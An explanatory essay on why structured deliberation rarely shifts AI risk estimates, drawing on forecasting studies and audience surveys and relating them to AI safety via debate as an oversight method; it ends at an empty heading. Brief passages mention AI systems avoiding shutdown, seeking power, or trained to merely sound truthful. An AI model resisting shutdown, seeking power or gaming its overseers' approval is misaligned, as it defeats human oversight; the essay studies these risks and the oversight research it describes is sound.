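# Why long deliberation rarely changes AI risk estimates, and what that means for oversight by debate

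## Probability estimates, deliberation and oversight by debate

An AI risk estimate is a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a stated disaster by a stated date, such as a 3% chance of human extinction by 2100. These estimates let people compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics, but they differ enormously among informed people. An obvious remedy is deliberation, a structured exchange of reasons among people who may change their judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organization that studies how people make predictions, has tried it twice. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament with four months of discussion, in which neither camp materially changed the other's estimates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a smaller follow-up,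 in which 22 people who disagreed sharply worked on the disagreement for eight weeks and ended up almost as far apart as they began.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes supervising AI systems by having two of them argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may know far less than either and who picks a winner. If months of good-faith argument left well-informed forecasters roughly where they started, it is fair to wonder why argument should lead a judge to the truth on questions the judge could not answer alone. The comparison is less direct than it looks, though, because of what the forecasters were estimating and how far an argument would have had to move their estimates.

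### Which disaster, and by when

People use "AI risk" for disasters of very different sizes. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the tournament's two definitions. A catastrophe meant that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI wipes out humanity or reduces it to fewer than 5,000 people. A catastrophe could therefore leave about seven billion people alive. The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. The estimates also depend on the date. The experts' median for extinction was 1.1% by 2050 and 0.02% by 2030.

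"Existential catastrophe" is a broader term than extinction, but writers disagree on how much broader. Rosenberg and colleagues counted either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which annual world output stays under $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars), or the population under one million, for at least a million consecutive years, starting before 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which Hadshar quotes for comparison, is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and his estimates run to 2120. His definition includes futures in which many people survive under a permanent and terrible order. It also requires a judgment about what humanity's potential is, so two people could disagree about whether the same future was a catastrophe. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether a purely descriptive definition is possible. The thresholds used by Rosenberg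 and colleagues are an attempt at one, because a forecasting question needs an answer that both sides will accept.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked an audience about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They gave no date by which this would happen, and told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. If humanity were numerous and prosperous but had lost all control to machines, that would count as a yes under their question but not under the one Rosenberg and colleagues used. A 50% estimate on one questionnaire and a 5% estimate on another may therefore reflect less disagreement than they seem to, or a different disagreement.

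Even specialists can confuse estimates of extinction from AI with estimates of extinction from any cause. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament paper, said in an interview that he thought the AI extinction estimates were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Those were the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause. The medians for AI alone were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

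### Superforecasters and domain experts

That other group was the superforecasters, generalists with a record of very accurate forecasts on short-run questions. They were first identified in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The organizers put the top 2% from the first year into elite teams, which then beat all the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, report that for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, these forecasters did not fall back toward the average, as they should have if luck explained their first-year results.

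The tournament included domain experts, people who specialize in the subject of a question, on several threats. The 3% figure is the median of the 29 AI experts who answered that question. The follow-up study drew on a narrower set. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and members of the wider effective altruism community (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) referred domain experts for a "concerned" group of eleven. The median concerned participant began at 25% for existential catastrophe by 2100, but the institute wanted two groups that disagreed strongly, so that number does not represent the opinion of AI experts in general. Some domain experts were also among the eleven "skeptics", a group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

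The forecasting record so far gives little help in choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3%. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and Hadshar notes how little evidence there is that their skill carries over to technical fields or distant dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have known answers, and on these the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Although the experts came closer on AI, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions did not correlate with their estimates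 of long-run risk.

### How far an argument has to move someone

The probability that a person holds before considering an argument or a piece of evidence is that person's prior. Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a prior should change, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. The rule is then:

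**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate.

At the start of the follow-up study, the median estimate was 0.1% among the skeptics and 25% in the concerned group, or odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. To move from the first estimate to the second, a skeptic would have to multiply their odds by (1/3) ÷ (1/999) = 333. That requires evidence 333 times as probable in a world where AI goes on to cause an existential catastrophe as in a world where it does not. Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to this, but even eight independent findings, each twice as probable if the catastrophe is coming, would multiply the odds by only 256. Theoretical arguments are especially unlikely to provide enough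 evidence, because clever people can probably construct a plausible case for danger whether or not the danger is real. To the extent that they can, the existence of such a case is weak evidence.

Karger and colleagues remark that the lack of movement in the tournament would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents sifting through elusive clues, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, with no prospect of embarrassing feedback on questions about the distant future. They may well be right, but the lack of movement alone does not show that anybody reasoned badly. Bayes' rule does not require two people to assign the same likelihood ratio to the same argument. If one thinks it is worth a factor of 50 and the other a factor of 1.1, their estimates can stay far apart even though both follow the rule.

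The size of the gap between 0.1% and 25% depends on the scale. The difference is 24.9 percentage points, but Karger, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, calls it 250-fold, which is the ratio of the two probabilities. In log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, the gap is ln 333, or about 5.8. On that scale, a given likelihood ratio shifts every estimate by the same amount, whatever its starting point.

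The choice between percentage points and log-odds can reverse the result. Suppose a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned participant at 25% both accept a finding with a likelihood ratio of 10. The skeptic rises to about 1% and the concerned participant to about 77%. The gap triples in percentage points but stays the same in log-odds, which seems the better description because both people multiplied their odds by the same factor. If the finding were instead reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of one tenth, the same starting estimates would fall to about 0.01% and 3%. The estimates would converge in percentage points (the gap between them would shrink), but the two people's odds would still differ by a factor of 333.

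At the end of the real study, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The gap had shrunk by a fifth in percentage points and by about 8% in log-odds. Percentage points matter to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected losses rise in proportion to probability. Log-odds better indicate how much persuasion is still needed.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones. But a supervisor who cannot tell true answers from false ones cannot know which to reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that training on human approval will then produce systems that merely sound truthful.

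In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system won, and each system tries only to win. The judge's decisions serve as the reward during training. After training, a system can answer without a debate.

Their everyday example is a vacation. Asked where the judge should go, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. This goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge did not have to remember the passport or know about the expedited service, because each debater had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other. All of this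 rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues state outright and regard as a matter for experiment: that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". (They also have a mathematical argument about what a limited judge could decide if both sides played perfectly.)

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with a setup that has no opponent, usually consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks questions. The adviser will not volunteer facts that count against its answer, so the judge has to think of them unaided. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer. The comparison is imperfect because Michael and colleagues made their consultant defend the wrong answer half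 the time, and an ordinary chatbot has no such instruction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore recommends "open" consultancy as a cleaner baseline, since it does not force the adviser to argue for a wrong answer.

### Agreement, accuracy and verdict

Deliberation can bring participants closer to agreement, bring them closer to the truth, or help a listener work out who is right even if no participant changes their mind. Any one of these can happen without the other two.

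The forecasting studies are best known for failing to produce agreement. Agreement doesn't imply accuracy, since two forecasters who meet at 10% have converged even if 0.1% was the better number. It is also uncommon among scholars who seek it. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study meant to find what would settle their dispute. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participants in such projects described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated. Many participants did gain a more nuanced understanding of the problem, which a measure of agreement would miss.

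We can't check a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known. For extinction by 2100 that will take many decades, as Hadshar says, so nobody can tell whether the tournament's discussions made those forecasts better or worse. On the 38 resolved questions, the median of the participants' forecasts beat individual forecasters by roughly one standard deviation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Taking a median cancels some of people's errors against each other, so it can improve accuracy without anyone being persuaded to agree.

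In a debate before a judge, the judge decides the outcome, and the debaters' own opinions don't matter. Irving and colleagues give an example in which Alice suggests a trip to Alaska and her opponent suggests Bali. If Alice then replies, "Wait, no... Hawaii!", they say she should lose because she has abandoned Alaska, though the same remark would be progress among friends planning a trip. They concede that this rule is unnatural by the standards of human discussion, in which both sides learn as they go. Some AI researchers also use the word "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* distinguishes this method from debate before a judge. Two debaters who never change their positions may be ideal for a judge, even though they would be a failure if the aim were agreement.

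A verdict also requires less of an argument than a forecast does. Michael and colleagues' judges answered questions about fictional stories they had not read, and in 91% of debates they began with probabilities between 45% and 55%. A judge who starts at 45% on the right answer needs a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 to reach 55% and pick correctly. A judge who starts at even odds needs a ratio of 19 to reach 95% confidence, while a skeptic who starts at 0.1% would need about 19,000 to become that confident of an existential catastrophe. A verdict can also hide large disagreements. If asked for a yes or no on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, the median skeptic at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25% would both have to answer no.

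## Two studies in which forecasters argued at length about AI risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants and covered AI, biological threats, climate change and nuclear war. In their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers said that participants would write explanations meant to change other people's views in the right direction. The organizers could measure whether participants changed their views, but for risks this remote, nobody could check whether the changes were in the right direction.

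### How the tournament worked

Participants forecast on 59 questions in four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that everyone began by forecasting alone. The organizers then formed online groups made up of either superforecasters or domain experts. After that, they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants could keep revising their forecasts until October 31.

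The solo forecasts recorded what people believed before they heard from anyone else, and the single-type groups gave each camp time to prepare its case before it met the other. Grouping people this way may also have made them less willing to change their minds. One participant, in a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness".

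The organizers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for the distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which a forecaster earns money by correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. The hope is that skilled people who are all trying to guess one another's best judgment will converge on what the evidence supports. In a randomized experiment, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did. They gave bonuses to people who both predicted the others well and wrote persuasive rationales. Participants therefore had good reason to learn what the other side thought and to argue well, but much less reason to be open to persuasion on the distant questions, since a person can predict an opponent's number accurately without believing it.

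### Few minds changed

These were the median forecasts for 2100. The experts are AI specialists in the AI rows and specialists from all of the tournament's subjects in the other rows.

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

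The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', while their median for catastrophe from any cause was little more than twice as high. In percentage points, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Four months of discussion did not change this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute says that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants and despite financial incentives to persuade others.

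Karger and colleagues suggest that people were looking for confirmation, and the version of their paper published in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025 cites two patterns in the forecasts as support. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-run AI forecasts would be.

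The extreme long-run forecasts are weak evidence for this explanation. Someone who expects danger only from systems far beyond anything due in the next few years has no reason to make unusual forecasts about those years. The overestimates are harder to explain away, because participants could see one another's forecasts and stood to earn money by guessing them correctly. But people can misjudge what others believe without misjudging the evidence about AI.

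The institute also found that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. But most people who finished the tournament were superforecasters, whose estimates were low, so someone with a low estimate could have predicted the crowd fairly well just by assuming that others agreed. The finding therefore doesn't show that the lower estimates are better.

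### Drop-out, effort and anonymity

Published accounts differ on whether the 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse. The drop-out figures suggest 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the paper's two versions, the journal article reports that 111 people completed all four stages, including 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement gives drop-out rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The completion counts match those rates if 89 superforecasters and 80 experts started, but would give 10% and 56% if the group sizes were swapped.

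About half of the experts left before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusual. The same reader argued that joining a months-long tournament on human extinction is much stranger for an academic than for a superforecaster, so the experts who took part were probably more open than most to unorthodox ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This selection could explain part of the gap between the groups. It does less to explain why the gap persisted, unless the experts who left were the ones most willing to change their minds, which is unknown.

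Several participants complained about the discussions. One commented below the announcement that written comments exchanged hours or days apart might not be adequate for such complicated subjects, and had wanted to set up calls. Another spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited so long for feedback that they no longer remembered the details well. This participant described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A superforecaster who took part thought the organizers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions, and that further discussion achieved very little after a couple of weeks. Another participant remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are the recollections of a few people who chose to comment. The institute's finding about the most active participants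 suggests that low effort does not fully explain why the discussions rarely changed estimates.

The tournament borrowed from the Delphi method, in which experts forecast anonymously, see what the others said and forecast again. Unlike in Delphi, participants were not necessarily anonymous after the solo stage. *Deep Analysis* quotes Karger and colleagues as saying that this choice "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private, when they have no public position to defend.

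The Unjournal (2024), which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of the paper. *Deep Analysis* lists the evaluators' concerns, including that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly and that drop-out may have biased the results. The evaluators also asked whether showing participants earlier forecasts had anchored them, pulling their answers toward those numbers. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. That may have kept some experts near 5%, but it can't account for the whole difference between the groups, since the superforecasters had the same list and ended at 0.38%.

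Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When the researchers surveyed the public, asking for odds ("1 in X") instead of percentages cut the median estimate of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected superforecasters to be less affected by the format because they are fluent with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter for an estimate like 0.38%. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

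### Eight weeks with 22 people

The institute ran its second study in April and May 2023, and *Risk Analysis* published it in December 2025. This study addressed several of these complaints. It covered one subject instead of 59 questions, and its eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants talked on video calls as well as in writing, with moderators. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to work out why they disagreed and to look for questions whose answers would change either side's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

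| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1.2 |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 0.75 |
| Gap in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | |

The gap between the two groups shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. The choice of scale also affects how much of the convergence is attributed to each group. In percentage points, practically all of it came from the concerned group. In log-odds, the skeptics contributed almost two fifths, because going from 0.10% to 0.12% multiplies the odds by 1.2. The movement was slight on either scale. If we treat everything that happened in those eight weeks as a single piece of evidence, its likelihood ratio was about 1.2 for the median skeptic, who would have needed a ratio of 333 to reach the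 concerned group's starting point.

Even this small convergence may have had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had been paying more attention to AI risk since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. They could have learned this outside the project. Many other participants also gave reasons unrelated to arguments made during the project.

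A control group would have helped. If the researchers had asked similar people for forecasts in April and again at the end of May, with no discussion in between, the change would have shown how much news and regression toward the mean shift forecasts on their own. Regression matters because the researchers chose people for their strong disagreement, and some of them probably gave a more extreme answer at the start than they would have given on another day. Those people would drift back toward the middle even without discussion. The groups were also small. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest answer, so one or two people can shift it. The study is good evidence that eight weeks of serious argument need not bring such people together, but much weaker evidence about how AI experts or superforecasters in general would respond.

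### Did the two sides understand each other?

After the tournament, the writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. He thought a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, might not have been enough for even a smart person to absorb them. If so, spending 25 to 100 hours per person on AI alone should have helped. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the groups could summarize each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. They consider this moderate evidence against poor engagement as the explanation for the disagreement.

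In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger said there was no evidence that participants would have agreed even after 1,000 hours. Nobody has tried it, so there is also no evidence that they would have kept disagreeing. The institute asks whether more time, or meeting in person, would have made a difference.

The concerned group began its summary of its own position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, and that some of them seem unlikely. The skeptics' summary of that position left this out, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's own account of the study. The skeptics may have understood each argument and still missed how the concerned group fitted them together.

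### Would events by 2030 settle the dispute?

Perhaps the groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, events would soon start to settle the disagreement, and participants could say in advance which events would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to forecast candidate cruxes of this kind, and to say how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if each one happened. The researchers then graded the cruxes on two measures.

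The value of information is the amount by which a person can expect the answer to a question to change their own estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a concerned participant who puts existential catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average out to the original one:

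**0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%**

This holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. A person who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. So the value of a question depends on how far apart the possible estimates are and how likely each one is.

For comparison, an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of this participant's uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a certainty and highest, at one bit, for a 50% chance. An estimate of 25% has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Resolving the crux would leave 0.77 bits on average, so the crux is about 5% as informative as the oracle. In a matching example, a skeptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on how the crux resolves, which makes that crux about 9% as informative as the oracle. Rosenberg and colleagues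 report that at least half of the participants in each group had some question at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

Some alarming events had no value as cruxes. In the study's published data, *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic under the alias Eve put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 3%. Eve saw a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be behind at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and that a cybersecurity breach would have killed or injured at least a hundred people. Eve's extinction estimate would have stayed at 3% if both had happened, so the value of information was zero.

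An event can also have a low value because a person thinks it unlikely. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said that the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, and that such a finding would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That tenfold increase would move them, in log-odds, about two fifths of the way to the concerned group's starting point. But they expected no such finding, and without one their estimate would fall only slightly, to about 0.09%. By these numbers, about nine tenths of the risk the skeptics saw was in futures without such a finding by 2030.

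The second measure, the value of discrimination, is how much the answer to a question would narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates, on average. Suppose a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% gives an alarming test result a 50% chance, and would move to 35% if it occurred and to 15% if it didn't. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% gives the result a 1% chance, and would move to 1% or to 0.09%. If the result occurs, both become more worried, and the gap grows from 24.9 points to 34. If it doesn't, the gap falls to about 15. The skeptic is almost sure that it won't occur, so she expects the gap to close by nearly ten points, while the concerned participant expects it to close by less than half a point.

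The example depends on the two people disagreeing about how likely the test result is. If they agreed on its likelihood, and the more worried person stayed more worried whatever the result, the gap in percentage points would not change on average, because each person's possible later estimates average out to their present one. The choice of scale matters again, because the alarming result widens the gap in percentage points but shrinks it by almost a third in log-odds.

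In the real study, the METR question was the crux that would narrow the gap most. For the median pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow their 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points on average, or roughly 5%. The institute notes that a much better single question probably could not exist, because the two sides would already disagree less if it did.

This counts against the idea that different expectations for 2030 explain the dispute. So does the tournament, where experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments. Events by 2030 might still change the gap, because participants judged the cruxes one at a time and the researchers don't know how people would respond to several at once. Five alarming results together might persuade a skeptic who could have explained away any one of them. Better questions may also exist. McCaslin,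 Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) generated 75 more for *Conditional Trees* by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Another was a year-long war between major powers, perhaps because participants thought it would set off a race to build AI. The skeptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power in harmful ways. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, which take up much of the public argument, were weak cruxes for both groups.

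For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would probably treat a change of mind among peers they trust as a sign that something surprising had come to light, though they allow that the explanation may be conformity. Treating it as a sign would be sensible, but if each person waits for trusted peers to change their minds first, a group's estimates can stay the same for a long time.

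### The same danger, centuries apart

The groups agreed far more about the distant future than about this century. The researchers asked how likely it was that at least one of a set of bad outcomes would happen in the next thousand years. The set included extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI misalignment, accidents or misuse. The concerned group's median was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%.

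For the skeptics, this is 250 times their final estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100. The two questions differ in both the deadline and how bad the outcome has to be, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the increase comes from the extra nine centuries. Two people can also give similar totals when one mostly fears extinction and the other a long decline in well-being. Still, many skeptics clearly did not think AI was safe. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy response would be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies was 1% or 25%.

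Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group. They differed on what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. (Participants did not all regard this as a bad outcome.)

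Some skeptics argued that the delay would be this long because AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and because even an AI that could do most cognitive tasks would leave many tasks that require people. Karger suggested that the two groups may have agreed on the wording about 95% of domains but pictured different machines. If the skeptics imagined a very capable office worker and the concerned group imagined something that could outwit governments, their similar answers of 90% and 88% would be weak evidence that they agreed.

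Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that differing long-term expectations explain much of the dispute. The groups disagreed about when vastly superhuman AI would arrive, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every living human would stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. Identifying these differences helps explain the dispute but doesn't make it easier to resolve, because hardly any of them can be checked soon.

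### Base rates and long chains of argument

The researchers' remaining hypothesis was that the groups differed in worldview, meaning assumptions that go well beyond AI. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has often happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when many large mammals died out as humans spread across the continents. In the earlier tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which Karger takes to suggest a general belief about how fragile the world is. Part of the pattern could also come from a habit of giving high or low numbers.

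The skeptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group gave them more weight. The usual reason for distrust is that probabilities multiply. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has a 79% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all six is about 24%. If each has a 32% chance, the total is about 0.1%. Those totals are close to where the two groups began. Settling a single point changes the total little. If someone who gave each step 32% accepted 79% for one of them, their total would rise only to about 0.26%.

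Multiplying probabilities can also produce a high estimate of risk. If survival requires six things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, humanity has a 53% chance of surviving. The concerned group put this form of argument first, and the skeptics' summary left it out. Each side can therefore accuse the other of relying on a long chain of assumptions, and the arithmetic doesn't show which description of the problem is correct.

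Readers argued about this in the comments on the institute's summary, and one doubted that the difference was a matter of worldview. To show that it was, this reader argued, the researchers would need to know whether the concerned participants also trusted long arguments on other subjects. If they trusted such arguments only about AI, they might be making a special exception for an idea they were attached to. The summary had listed this among the questions for further research.

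Another reader thought that the concerned group had little choice. Nothing like an AI catastrophe has happened before, so a skeptic can point to the historical record. Anyone who expects a break with that record has to explain how it would happen, and the explanation will have several steps. The doubter replied that people don't earn credit for defending the harder position. In the doubter's view, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and if one fails to persuade a group of people with excellent forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough.

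The warning about complicated arguments is sound, but the skeptics' unchanged estimates are weaker evidence than this reply suggests. They are informative only to the extent that a sound argument would have changed the skeptics' minds. The researchers report that the skeptics typically found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive but would have responded to real-world demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Such people would mostly have kept their estimates whether the theory was right or wrong. A good record in short-run forecasting doesn't guarantee accuracy about AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had underestimated progress on the tournament's AI benchmarks by more than the experts had.

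Both groups could also find support in the historical record. They both used base rates, meaning how often things of a given kind have happened in the past, but disagreed about which kind of thing AI is. The base rate of human extinction is zero so far if AI is one more new technology, but the precedents are grim if it is the arrival of a more intelligent species. Both groups acknowledged that base rates are harder to use for an unprecedented event, because it is unclear what to compare it with. More data about the past won't settle which comparison is right, which may be one reason why people could exchange evidence for eight weeks and still hold their positions. Disagreement also persists in some mathematical models even when everyone reasons carefully.

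Most of the study's short-term questions resolve by 2030, and the results will show which group better predicted the years until then. The institute leaves open how much that should count in favor of the group's estimate for 2100. The results would be a weak test of the median skeptic, who expects AI to displace humans more than four centuries later.

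## What surveys, expert panels and audience votes show about who changes their mind

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited their 22 participants because they already disagreed strongly about AI risk. Most audiences include people who have hardly thought about it, and Kestin and Soares measured how one evening's discussion affected a mixed group. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

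### Newcomers moved and experts did not

Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from 50% to 70%. That overstates the change, because respondents chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median could only move from one range's midpoint to another's. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

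| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers and experts started with similar estimates but ended the evening further apart. The experts may have had good reason not to move. Under Bayes' rule, an argument that someone has already taken into account has a likelihood ratio of 1, so hearing it summarized should not change their estimate. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have given more weight to objections, such as the idea that models trained on human writing are better placed to interpret human goals. But only two of the ten experts changed their estimates at all, which is too few to explain with any confidence.

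The study had no control group. Something about the evening probably changed people's estimates, since news could hardly have shifted them within an hour or so. But it might have been the arguments, the speaker's authority, the mood of the room or a sense of which answer the organizers wanted. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and heard one main speaker, who then co-wrote the paper. Attendees rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just learned a lot might have remembered knowing less, and this could have produced part of the pattern in the table. The surveys cover a single evening, so they can't show whether the change lasted.

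### A vote on a debate with two sides

In June 2023 the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", with equal time for both sides. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. Afterward, 64% supported it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

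In a notice a few days later, Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. But that was the net swing, which doesn't measure how many people switched. If 20% of the audience had switched to opposing the motion and 17% had switched to supporting it, the swing would also have been three points. Even the direction of the swing is doubtful. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, explains that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and nobody outside knows how many people replied. A yes-or-no vote also misses many changes in people's probability estimates. Tegmark thought the probability of existential catastrophe was above 10%, so a voter whose estimate dropped from 60% to 15% could still have supported the motion.

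One reader who commented on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points but still moved toward Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the reader already knew and agreed with. This is one anecdote, but it fits the Harvard results. New arguments can move people more than arguments they find better, and a debate between well-known positions will contain few new arguments for anyone who follows the subject.

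### One argument and twelve estimates

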